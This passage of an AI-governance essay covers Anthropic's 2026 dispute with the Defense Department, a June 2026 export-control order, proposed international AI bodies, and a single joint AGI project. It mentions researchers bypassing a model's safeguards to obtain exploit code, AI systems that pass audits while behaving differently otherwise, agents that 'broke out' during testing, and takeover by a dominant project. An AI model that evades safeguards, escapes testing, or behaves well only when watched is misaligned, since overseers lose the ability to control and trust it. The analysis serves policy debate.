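Audits may be the least certain of these safeguards, because a system designed to pass tests could also behave well during an audit. Using several suppliers doesn't depend on detecting anything, but it requires several companies to remain near the frontier. Preventing a coup is therefore a reason to have more developers, even though having fewer might reduce the pressure to race. Strict rules covering several companies would ease this conflict.

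### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, concerned some uses of AI that could remove human checks. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Talks about putting its Claude models on a department platform broke down that September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The department wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

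On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. They also ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the official record behind these measures "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out, but the Defense Department invoked a rarely used law instead.

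Because the department relied on two statutes, Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the department had violated the company's right to free speech, and struck down the designation made under one statute. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its criticism and could not articulate any basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

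A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

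Anthropic asked the court in October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). For now the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the September ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

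The two rulings are compatible. The government may not punish a company for its opinions, but under the second statute it may treat the company's restrictions as a security risk. Anthropic argues that this could extend a law against hostile foreign actors to every government contractor. The concern is reasonable, because almost any software supplier controls what its product can do. Companies can still refuse under the ruling, but they would lose the department's business and receive a damaging label.

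In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic used its veto and survived. But its refusal could only prevent the department from using Claude in ways the company objected to, and the department could look for another supplier. If AGI Corp were the only company able to build AGI, its refusal would determine what the military could do. A government would be much less likely to tolerate that, whatever it had promised investors.

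### The June export-control order

The other dispute was over the government's power to stop a release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using this scheme to create compulsory licensing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that developers would have little ability to challenge a decision based on a classified record.

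The government acted before the scheme was in place. Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. The ban on foreign nationals came on 12 June, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

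The ban followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But if the results were right, the ban did little to keep the technique from attackers, who could use other models.

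The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean much more than fixing a security flaw.

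Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before the model's release, so early access alone did not prevent the dispute. The company now promised earlier and wider access, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. In less than three weeks, it had moved partway towards a public-private partnership, although Congress had passed no law requiring one.

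These events fit Forethought's prediction of hasty intervention quite well, but they also show that a government can intervene without taking permanent control. They expose a limit of Bostrom's model too, because a foreign investor in AGI Corp could keep every share and still lose access to its products overnight. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict exports, and hopes that profits and voting rights would partly make up for it. But these would do little to help a hospital or business that relied on the products and owned no shares.

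### Elected authority and the right to refuse

The case for elected authority is strongest on military matters, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If a supplier could decide which lawful operations the army carried out, another company might use the same power to obstruct a war that Congress had approved or to help a political ally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions, and says the limits he wanted concerned broad areas of use. But a ban on autonomous weapons inevitably affects some operations, so limits on use are hard to separate completely from operational decisions.

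Judges may also be poorly placed to choose military suppliers. When the Washington court declined in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In this reasoning, the court took the department's interests seriously but said little about the public's interest in having companies that can refuse.

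That interest comes partly from what developers know. Amodei argues that today's leading systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a developer may see such faults before a customer does. The interest also comes from the limits of the phrase "all lawful uses". Legislators wrote many surveillance laws when agencies needed people to read messages and follow suspects, so a practice can remain lawful after AI has made it possible to watch an entire population. If AI also replaces the officials who might have objected, the supplier could be one of the few parties outside the government able to refuse.

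A sensible rule would let a company state its limits before a sale and let the government buy elsewhere. It would stop the company from secretly changing a system once the military depends on it, and stop the government from punishing a refusal by attacking the company's unrelated business. The California ruling supports part of this rule. The Washington majority worried about secret or unexpected changes, but its reasoning also covers restrictions a company has openly declared, which goes too far if Henderson is right.

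The power to stop a release also needs a proper legal basis. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Congress could let officials stop a model immediately if they gave the company their evidence and a judge reviewed the order within days. The order would expire after two weeks unless the judge extended it. Under such a law, the government could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to justify the last few days of the ban in court.

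Congress could also decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, so that neither a company nor the department made the final decision. This would give Americans a democratic answer to both disputes, but it would do much less for foreigners. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans, the June order was aimed at foreigners, and a future Congress would have little electoral reason to treat them better.

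## Which tasks to give an international body, and what kind of body

An international body could give foreigners some of the protection that Congress has little reason to offer them, but only if states assign it a suitable task. A panel that publishes reports would not have told Australia about the Medicare breach, and an office that collects incident reports could not stop a dangerous training run. More intrusive tasks require more power and do more damage if performed badly, so it makes sense to start with the least intrusive task and ask what problem it would leave unsolved.

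### Six tasks, from shared science to a ban

Governments disagree about AI partly because they work from different evidence. A scientific body could assess the risks for all of them, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* calls this a Commission on Frontier AI, and also suggests a safety project that would give researchers computing power and access to leading models. Neither would need authority over any state, though the researchers would need AI companies' cooperation. The paper warns that there is little research to summarise, that politics could distort the results, and that a safety project might take researchers away from the leading laboratories. Failure would waste some money and talent, but a mistaken report that persuaded governments a dangerous system was safe would be more serious.

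Incident reporting addresses a narrower problem. A victim in one country may depend on a company in another to learn of an attack. States would have to oblige their own developers to report, and an international office would pass the warnings on. The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 is an encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, by which time Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. By September, states had adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. A reporting office could fail by leaking details of a flaw to attackers or by making companies afraid to look for incidents, but states could repair or replace it fairly easily.

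Common standards would let regulators rely on one another's tests, so companies would not have to repeat them in every country. Writing standards takes expertise more than authority. The International Organization for Standardization, which was not created by treaty, has published more than 24,500 of them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that a standards body would have to draw on the expertise of the companies it was writing rules for. If a standard became outdated, a company could claim that its model was safe because it had passed a test that missed the danger. Countries could limit this damage by treating the common standard as a minimum and adding their own rules.

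Standards achieve little where a government ignores them. To deal with this, an international body can certify countries by judging their laws and how well officials enforce them. The body needs permission to audit governments, and its members must be willing to restrict trade with countries that fail. If the body certified a country with a weak regulator, every country that relied on the certificate would make the same mistake.

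Certification still depends on national regulators being honest about their own companies. International inspectors could check for themselves, but they would need a right to enter laboratories and data centres. They might also take secrets back to their own countries, which many people believe has happened at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Or they might miss a violation and give false reassurance. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared but did not detect its secret weapons programme.

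A limit or ban on development is meant for a danger that testing and inspection can't make acceptable, such as a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. It could also end the race, because a team gains nothing by skimping on safety in a system it isn't allowed to build. But somebody must be able to use sanctions or, as a last resort, force to stop a state that refuses to comply. A ban could do harm if careful countries stopped while a careless one continued in secret. Even a ban that everyone obeyed could do harm if it was unnecessary, because people would go without medicines and other benefits that advanced AI might have brought.

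The more intrusive tasks depend on the less intrusive ones. Inspectors need an agreed standard to inspect against, and a ban needs some means of inspection. But states can share incident reports without agreeing on anything else. This is a good reason to start with the less intrusive tasks, unless the danger is likely to arrive before states reach the more intrusive ones.

### What earlier institutions suggest

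States must also decide whether to give these tasks to one body or several. Cihon and colleagues studied this question using research on how international institutions overlap, along with historical cases from trade, the environment, security and other fields where it had mattered whether authority was centralised. They considered six issues and deliberately did not assume any particular design.

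One argument for a central body is that it could have more political power than several separate ones. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states encouraged the use of HFCs to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, but no authority stood above both the ozone treaty and the climate treaties, and states took nearly three decades to agree to phase HFCs down. The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a sign of strength, but it also shows that a powerful body can discourage useful rules outside its own field.

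Efficiency and participation also favour centralisation. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements have led to "treaty congestion", in which poorer states struggle to keep up with meetings and reporting duties. Cihon and colleagues already saw a similar problem in AI, where civil society groups struggled to attend meetings around the world.

Slowness and brittleness count against a central body. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Talks on new technologies tend to be especially slow when a few states have most of the technology and companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI. A brittle institution cannot adapt to new problems or resist capture. Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's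 difficulty in reforming its rulemaking in the 1990s. One central body gives lobbyists a single target, but a powerful company can also afford to send people to a dozen small bodies, which its critics often can't.

Another reason for caution is that treaties often have to trade breadth (many members) against depth (strict rules). Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left anyway. Separate agreements on narrower subjects can win over states that would refuse a comprehensive treaty. Some scholars think a US-led partnership of Asian and Pacific countries helped by obtaining voluntary climate promises from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

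Forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body is likely to give the preferred result, can help or harm. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade conference to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Campaigners against landmines left a slow forum and obtained a ban through a new treaty. A single international body would make both the harmful and the helpful uses of forum shopping harder.

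A central body can prevent contradictory policies, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate without one. For example, many trade agreements came together in the WTO, although this took decades.

These cases illustrate the arguments but don't test them, because Cihon and colleagues did not count how often central bodies succeed. They also note that the WTO, their best example, may owe its power more to American support than to its structure. If so, an AI body with the same structure but without that support would be much weaker.

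Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", meaning worse than the existing patchwork of bodies, not worse than having no governance at all. Such a body could block something better, and its public failure could discredit later proposals. States can reduce these risks by starting with a narrow set of tasks, renegotiating at fixed intervals, or letting the body's powers expire unless members renew them. In the meantime, Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps in the rules.

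### The Baruch Plan and the weaker agency that followed

After the Second World War, the United States proposed starting at the most intrusive end of the scale. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written by advisers to the State Department in March 1946, argued that inspection alone could not prevent countries from building atomic bombs, because much of the same material and equipment serves both reactors and bombs. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage the dangerous activities, beginning with uranium mines, and leave only safer work to individual countries. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that a state which seized those on its territory would alert everyone else.

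Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a version of this to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states first banning and destroying atomic weapons, then discussing controls. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs with no reliable way to check what the Soviet Union was building. The veto was another obstacle, since the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in the United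 Nations in 1946.

Neither government stopped its weapons work during the talks. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, and Soviet scientists were already trying to build one. On 30 December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A plan without Baruch's additions might have had a better chance, but Stalin wanted a bomb, so it could easily have failed too.

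States eventually created a much weaker body, the IAEA. President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech. It was meant to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that the help it gave did not serve a military purpose. It did not own the world's uranium and could not forbid weapons. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

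The agency later gained stronger powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, which obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept its checks on all their nuclear material. In 1997, after the failure in Iraq, the agency's board approved a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. The NPT now has 191 parties. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after joining and leaving.

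Belfield finds this history encouraging because a modest agency gained members and authority over several decades. He is right that a weak start need not be permanent. But the agency was most successful at restraining countries that had no bombs, and it did little to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of them. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency that followed this pattern would have the least control over the countries where it was most needed. It might also have much less time. The world survived decades of weak nuclear inspection, but an intelligence explosion could be over before an AI agency had negotiated its first safeguards.

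### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, but a trained AI model is software that anyone with access can copy and send abroad in minutes. Belfield answers that training a frontier model is still a physical process that needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and that in some ways it is easier to control than nuclear technology. By his count, each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. His argument is strong as long as progress depends on very large training runs, and he accepts that better algorithms would weaken it. It supports controls on training much more than controls on models that already exist.

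AI also differs from nuclear weapons in being mostly private. The US government built the first bombs, and American law soon gave it a monopoly on owning bomb materials. Trager and colleagues report that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the federal government invested roughly $3 billion. An AI inspector would therefore have to enter private companies and examine valuable trade secrets. Governments would need domestic laws requiring companies to allow these inspections, and the companies would lobby against them.

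The most important difference between AI and nuclear technology may be how widely useful AI is. The IAEA rests on a bargain in which most countries give up nuclear weapons and receive help with peaceful nuclear energy. The bargain works because inspectors can usually tell whether a country is diverting material from a power station to a bomb. But an AI model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its computers or help an attacker break into them, so states can't easily give up one use and keep the other. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, add that nuclear energy was never a general-purpose technology. A strict limit on AI could affect almost every industry, so states have more reason to resist it than they have to resist limits on nuclear technology.

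It also helped the IAEA that both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. Trager and colleagues doubt that powerful states have such a shared interest in regulating AI. Belfield thinks joint tests of new models could create one by showing governments how dangerous the models are. This is plausible, but governments could also respond to a dangerous capability by wanting it for themselves.

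### An agency like the IAEA

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards for frontier AI, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits. A separate agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they complied with the safeguards, so they would have to accept oversight to build or run large models.

The agency would grow in stages. Government institutes that test AI would first evaluate new models and share their results, then agree on common methods. Monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and later include visits to data centres. This gradual approach makes the proposal more realistic than a new Baruch Plan. But the countries that make the chips and design the models would largely decide who could have them. To other countries, that may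 look more like a cartel than a world authority, so the promise to share benefits is essential to the bargain.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues took civil aviation as a model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees aviation safety, but relies on its member states to enforce its standards. If American officials find that a country's oversight falls short, they can bar its airlines from the United States, which gives any government with an airline to protect good reason to improve. Similarly, ports can detain or refuse ships from states with poor records.

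An International AI Organization would do the same for civilian AI. National regulators would license companies, large data centres and the training of models above a certain size, and the organization would certify countries where this system worked. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country could fail certification if its rules were too lax or it did not enforce them. Other members would then ban imports of products made with its AI, and could refuse to sell it chips. States that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies. Licences would cover development as well as sale, so they could apply to testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke out in 2026.

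Under a clever optional rule, a country must restrict trade with uncertified countries to keep its own certificate. International agreements often fail because each member hopes another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. With this rule, a member that did nothing would lose its own access to the market. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims, but they admit that if a few large markets left, a chain of exits could follow.

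That risk matters because the largest suppliers are the hardest to punish. Travellers can usually switch from a banned airline to another one. If the United States lost its certificate, other countries would have to give up many of the best models, and few would do so for long. Certification would therefore put the most pressure on countries such as Singapore or Brazil and the least on the two leading AI powers. It also excludes military and intelligence systems, and customs officers can't stop software at a border as easily as they can stop a ship. Certification is still a good way to keep careless developers from moving to countries with weak laws.

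### A network with no centre

Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, think consolidating AI governance would be premature. They prefer a network of national governments, safety institutes, international forums, standards bodies, companies and independent experts. Different members would work together on different problems, which would give the network the same resilience and room for experiment as overlapping national regulators.

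Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model. It has no central governing body. Instead, several loosely connected organisations agree on the technical rules that let its networks communicate. Kerry and colleagues concede that the internet's openness also helped harmful material spread, and that engineers had to add much of its security afterwards. Adding security to AI afterwards could be too late.

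A network suits research, incident reports and technical standards, because members usually gain by sharing these. It can also start immediately and include countries that would never sign the same treaty. But no member would have the power to stop another from training a dangerous model. Kerry and colleagues themselves expect the deepest cooperation among allies and only narrow agreement between the United States and China.

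### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that companies are likely to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. They have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Under the treaty, people could continue to use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Trager and colleagues also suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but they would require a licence for models above it.

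The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the treaty would presume that any unauthorised development beyond its limits was aimed at superintelligence.

A limit on training compute would not be enough, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued for five years, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what now takes 243 (3^5) times as much, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. They would therefore also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They accept that banning research is normally a bad idea. The ban is probably the most objectionable part of the treaty, but without it the compute limit would have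 to keep falling until it eventually covered ordinary computers.

An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and each would have a veto. To avoid the slowness of central institutions, a technical body could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This arrangement is sensible. The veto is more troublesome because the council would have to agree unanimously to inspect a suspicious site, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Unlike Baruch, Scher and colleagues give up some enforcement to make agreement more likely. They expect each government to use its own intelligence services to watch the other.

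Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger action to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They think these drawbacks are better than even a 10% chance of extinction, though they said in 2025 that the political will for the plan did not exist. Someone who thinks that developers will solve the control problem in time, or that superintelligence is far off, has much less reason to accept the drawbacks.

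Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a similar ban in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home, then build an international agreement enforced by export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. He repeated the call in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). His case is shorter than the draft treaty and does not say where research should stop. He answers doubts about cooperation by pointing out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation may explain that record as well as any treaty does, and it would not deter a developer who wrongly believed its system was safe.

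### Choosing between the four

| Design | What it checks | What a violator faces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Companies and data centres | Loss of access to advanced chips | Needs the leading powers to admit inspectors |
| Certification of countries | National laws and regulators | Loss of trade | Can't easily punish the largest suppliers |
| Network | Whatever members agree to share | No common penalty | Can't stop a determined developer |
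| Treaty against superintelligence | Large training runs and some research | Sanctions, possibly force | Depends on the United States and China, which can block inspections |

The best design depends on the danger. A network could have warned Australia about the Medicare breach much sooner if national laws had required companies to report incidents. Certification or an agency would do more about a careless developer in a country that depends on foreign chips and customers. Only an agreement between the United States and China could settle a race between them, because each is too powerful for other countries to coerce. That agreement might take the form of a ban.

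Most of these proposals have similar first steps, though their aims differ. Belfield starts with safety institutes that share test results, Trager and colleagues with regulators that share good practice, and Scher and colleagues with transparency and confidence-building measures before any full ban. States could therefore begin joint testing and incident reporting now, without first agreeing on how far to go eventually. They should give the first body a narrow task and a date by which members must renew it, so that they can replace it if the danger requires a stronger one.

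## Whether to build advanced AI in one joint project

In a joint project, several states would build advanced AI themselves in one organisation, rather than use agencies, certificates and treaties to govern AI that others build. Belfield, who proposed the agency modelled on the IAEA, also wants the United States and its allies to carry out the largest training runs together with their companies. He expects that almost nobody else could afford them. He estimates that a training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The allies would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it succeeded, and later absorb the remaining projects.

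Cost is a weak reason for a joint project so far, because companies had raised enough money from private investors when Bostrom considered the question in 2025. Belfield's other reasons matter more, namely that a joint project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a technology giant or a single state.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging developers would help, looking at racing, security and the concentration of power. Davidson and Hadshar, who call it a rough research note, mainly consider American developers, with China as the rival.

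A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect this to help less than it first appears. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also does some good, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

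A joint American project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a country with a larger lead feels less pressure to race. Pooling all the American chips might extend the American lead and leave time to pause before superintelligence. If the United States is six months ahead and a merger saves it another six, it has a year to spend on safety. But if China also merges its developers and saves six months, the American lead is still six months, and both countries reach the dangerous stage sooner.

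Other effects could shrink the lead. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and have fewer competing ideas. China might try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if the government had merged the companies to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment might be politically harder.

Security mostly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. A reader's comment on the article illustrated the advantage with invented numbers. If a thief has a 50% chance of success against one project, and an independent 50% chance against each of three companies, the chance of at least one theft from the three is about 88%. If the thief has to divide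 the effort and the chance per company falls to one in three, the total is still about 70%.

Davidson and Hadshar reply that the government could provide strong security for several companies, or require them to have it. In the reader's example, each company would have to keep the chance of theft down to about 21% for the three together to be as safe as the single project. That is demanding but not absurd, especially as a single project would be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal a model and would have a stronger motive to do so if the companies merged.

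The clearest effect of a joint project is that it would concentrate power. With no Western competitor, fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose a secret loyalty in its systems. The project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so the rest of society might have much weaker AI. It would also become closer to the government, since a president could give more attention to one project than to each of six.

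Rules could reduce this concentration, for example by requiring the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, and by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. A company with competitors has to sell its products to survive, but a monopoly would share its models only while the rules required it to.

They conclude that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. But they are more confident that the answer is very unclear, and say that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. They say they could be wrong if securing several companies proves impossible, if regulation fails to slow the Western race, if China lacks the chips to speed up, or if someone designs a single project with checks that work. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI,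 meaning AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended, at less than 10%, and a reader with a much higher estimate could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

Their objection applies most strongly to a project under one government. If the leading Western developers were in several countries, a merger would do more to reduce racing, because no single government could regulate them all. It would also combine more power in one organisation. Whether that is worse than an American monopoly depends on how well the member states could restrain each other in practice.

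### Fewer developers, fewer gambles

The main reply to Davidson and Hadshar came from the same reader, who compared each new AGI to a draw from Bostrom's urn of inventions. Some systems in the urn are misaligned, and one bad draw could be catastrophic. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of building such a system, the chance of at least one is about 14% with three developers and 26% with six. The reader thinks destroying humanity is easier than defending it, so having a safe AGI three months before somebody else built a dangerous one would help little.

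One of the authors answered that it might be equally true that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single careful company could discover how to control advanced AI and share the method. It could also produce experimental evidence of danger so convincing that the other developers changed course. The author compared five projects, two of which have solved the control problem, with one project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it:

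| If one safe AI can protect everyone | If one unsafe AI can destroy everyone |
|---|---|
| Five projects: safe | Five projects: disaster |
| One project: 40% chance of safety | One project: 40% chance of safety |

The dispute is largely about whether advanced AI favours defence or attack. The author expected a responsible project to matter more than a reckless one for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. A reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products. The reader later became more doubtful that customers would reward safer products, because many people had switched to more capable models that sometimes lied. The author agreed and had also become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better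 than one or six.

Every new model is a gamble, even when the same developer trains it, so merging developers would not be enough to limit the risk. A single project that trained six models would take six gambles. The reader wanted a controlled process in which nobody trained another system until they were confident that it would be safe, and considered strict rules on training a form of centralisation. The author expected the best arrangements with several projects to include such rules, but pointed out that no single project would then control the technology alone. A single project might find the rules easier to follow, because no Western rival could take advantage of a delay, but licensing several companies would leave power less concentrated.

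### If the first project came to rule

A successful joint project might gain far more power than its members had planned. Forethought warned that the board setting the AGI's aims in the first AGI project, whether joint or not, could become a world government in practice.

Speed matters because other countries need time to respond. They could catch up if AI improved gradually over a decade, but if the project went from AGI to superintelligence within months, everyone else might still have AI like today's. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, or disarm other powers without bloodshed. Forethought acknowledges that this is speculative. This outcome is more likely the longer the rapid progress lasts and the less the project relies on outsiders, such as another country that supplies its chips.

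If one government ran the project, other countries would have to restrain it, perhaps by threatening war or refusing to supply parts for chipmaking until it shared the model. A joint project would be harder to restrain from outside, because its members could control the whole chip supply chain and fewer powerful states would be non-members. The members themselves would therefore have to provide more of the restraint, which is why Forethought pays so much attention to who they are and how they vote.

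Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project open to every country. The United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy, and pushing for one might lead it to act alone. Forethought also fears that global membership would make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project.

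Forethought's other argument, which suggests that including everyone would add relatively little moral diversity, is less convincing. It rests on the fact that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Forethought may be right about diversity, but by the same arithmetic, excluding 90% of humanity would be a small loss, even though the excluded people would still have to live with the project's decisions.

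Forethought recommends giving countries in the coalition different numbers of votes. If every country had one vote, any country with fewer than 3.4 million people would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, which has about 340 million. Barbados, with roughly 280,000 people, would have about 1,200 times as much. Forethought says around 100 small countries would pass the 100-fold mark. Only about 60 UN members are that small, so the figure seems to include dependent territories, but the imbalance is a problem with either count.

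One vote per person would create a different problem, because AGI might let a country increase its population very quickly, either with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children, and so outvote everyone else. Forethought would therefore fix each country's share of the votes in advance. But if two countries of equal size each receive half the votes and one then grows tenfold for ordinary reasons, each of its citizens would have a tenth of the influence of a citizen in the other country. Forethought recognises this difficulty but doesn't resolve it.

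It also recommends making the first agreement temporary, with a binding duty to renegotiate after some years, because people could design a better system with AGI's help. Countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

These recommendations are tentative, and they conflict with the aim of giving the project a monopoly on AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* suggests that most of an international project's benefit would come from having that monopoly and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A coalition of democracies would exclude China, so it would have a monopoly only if China agreed to stop developing AGI or couldn't keep up.

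### CERN and Intelsat

Supporters of a joint project often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953. Member states pay according to national income, but each has one vote on its council. CERN does no military work and publishes its results.

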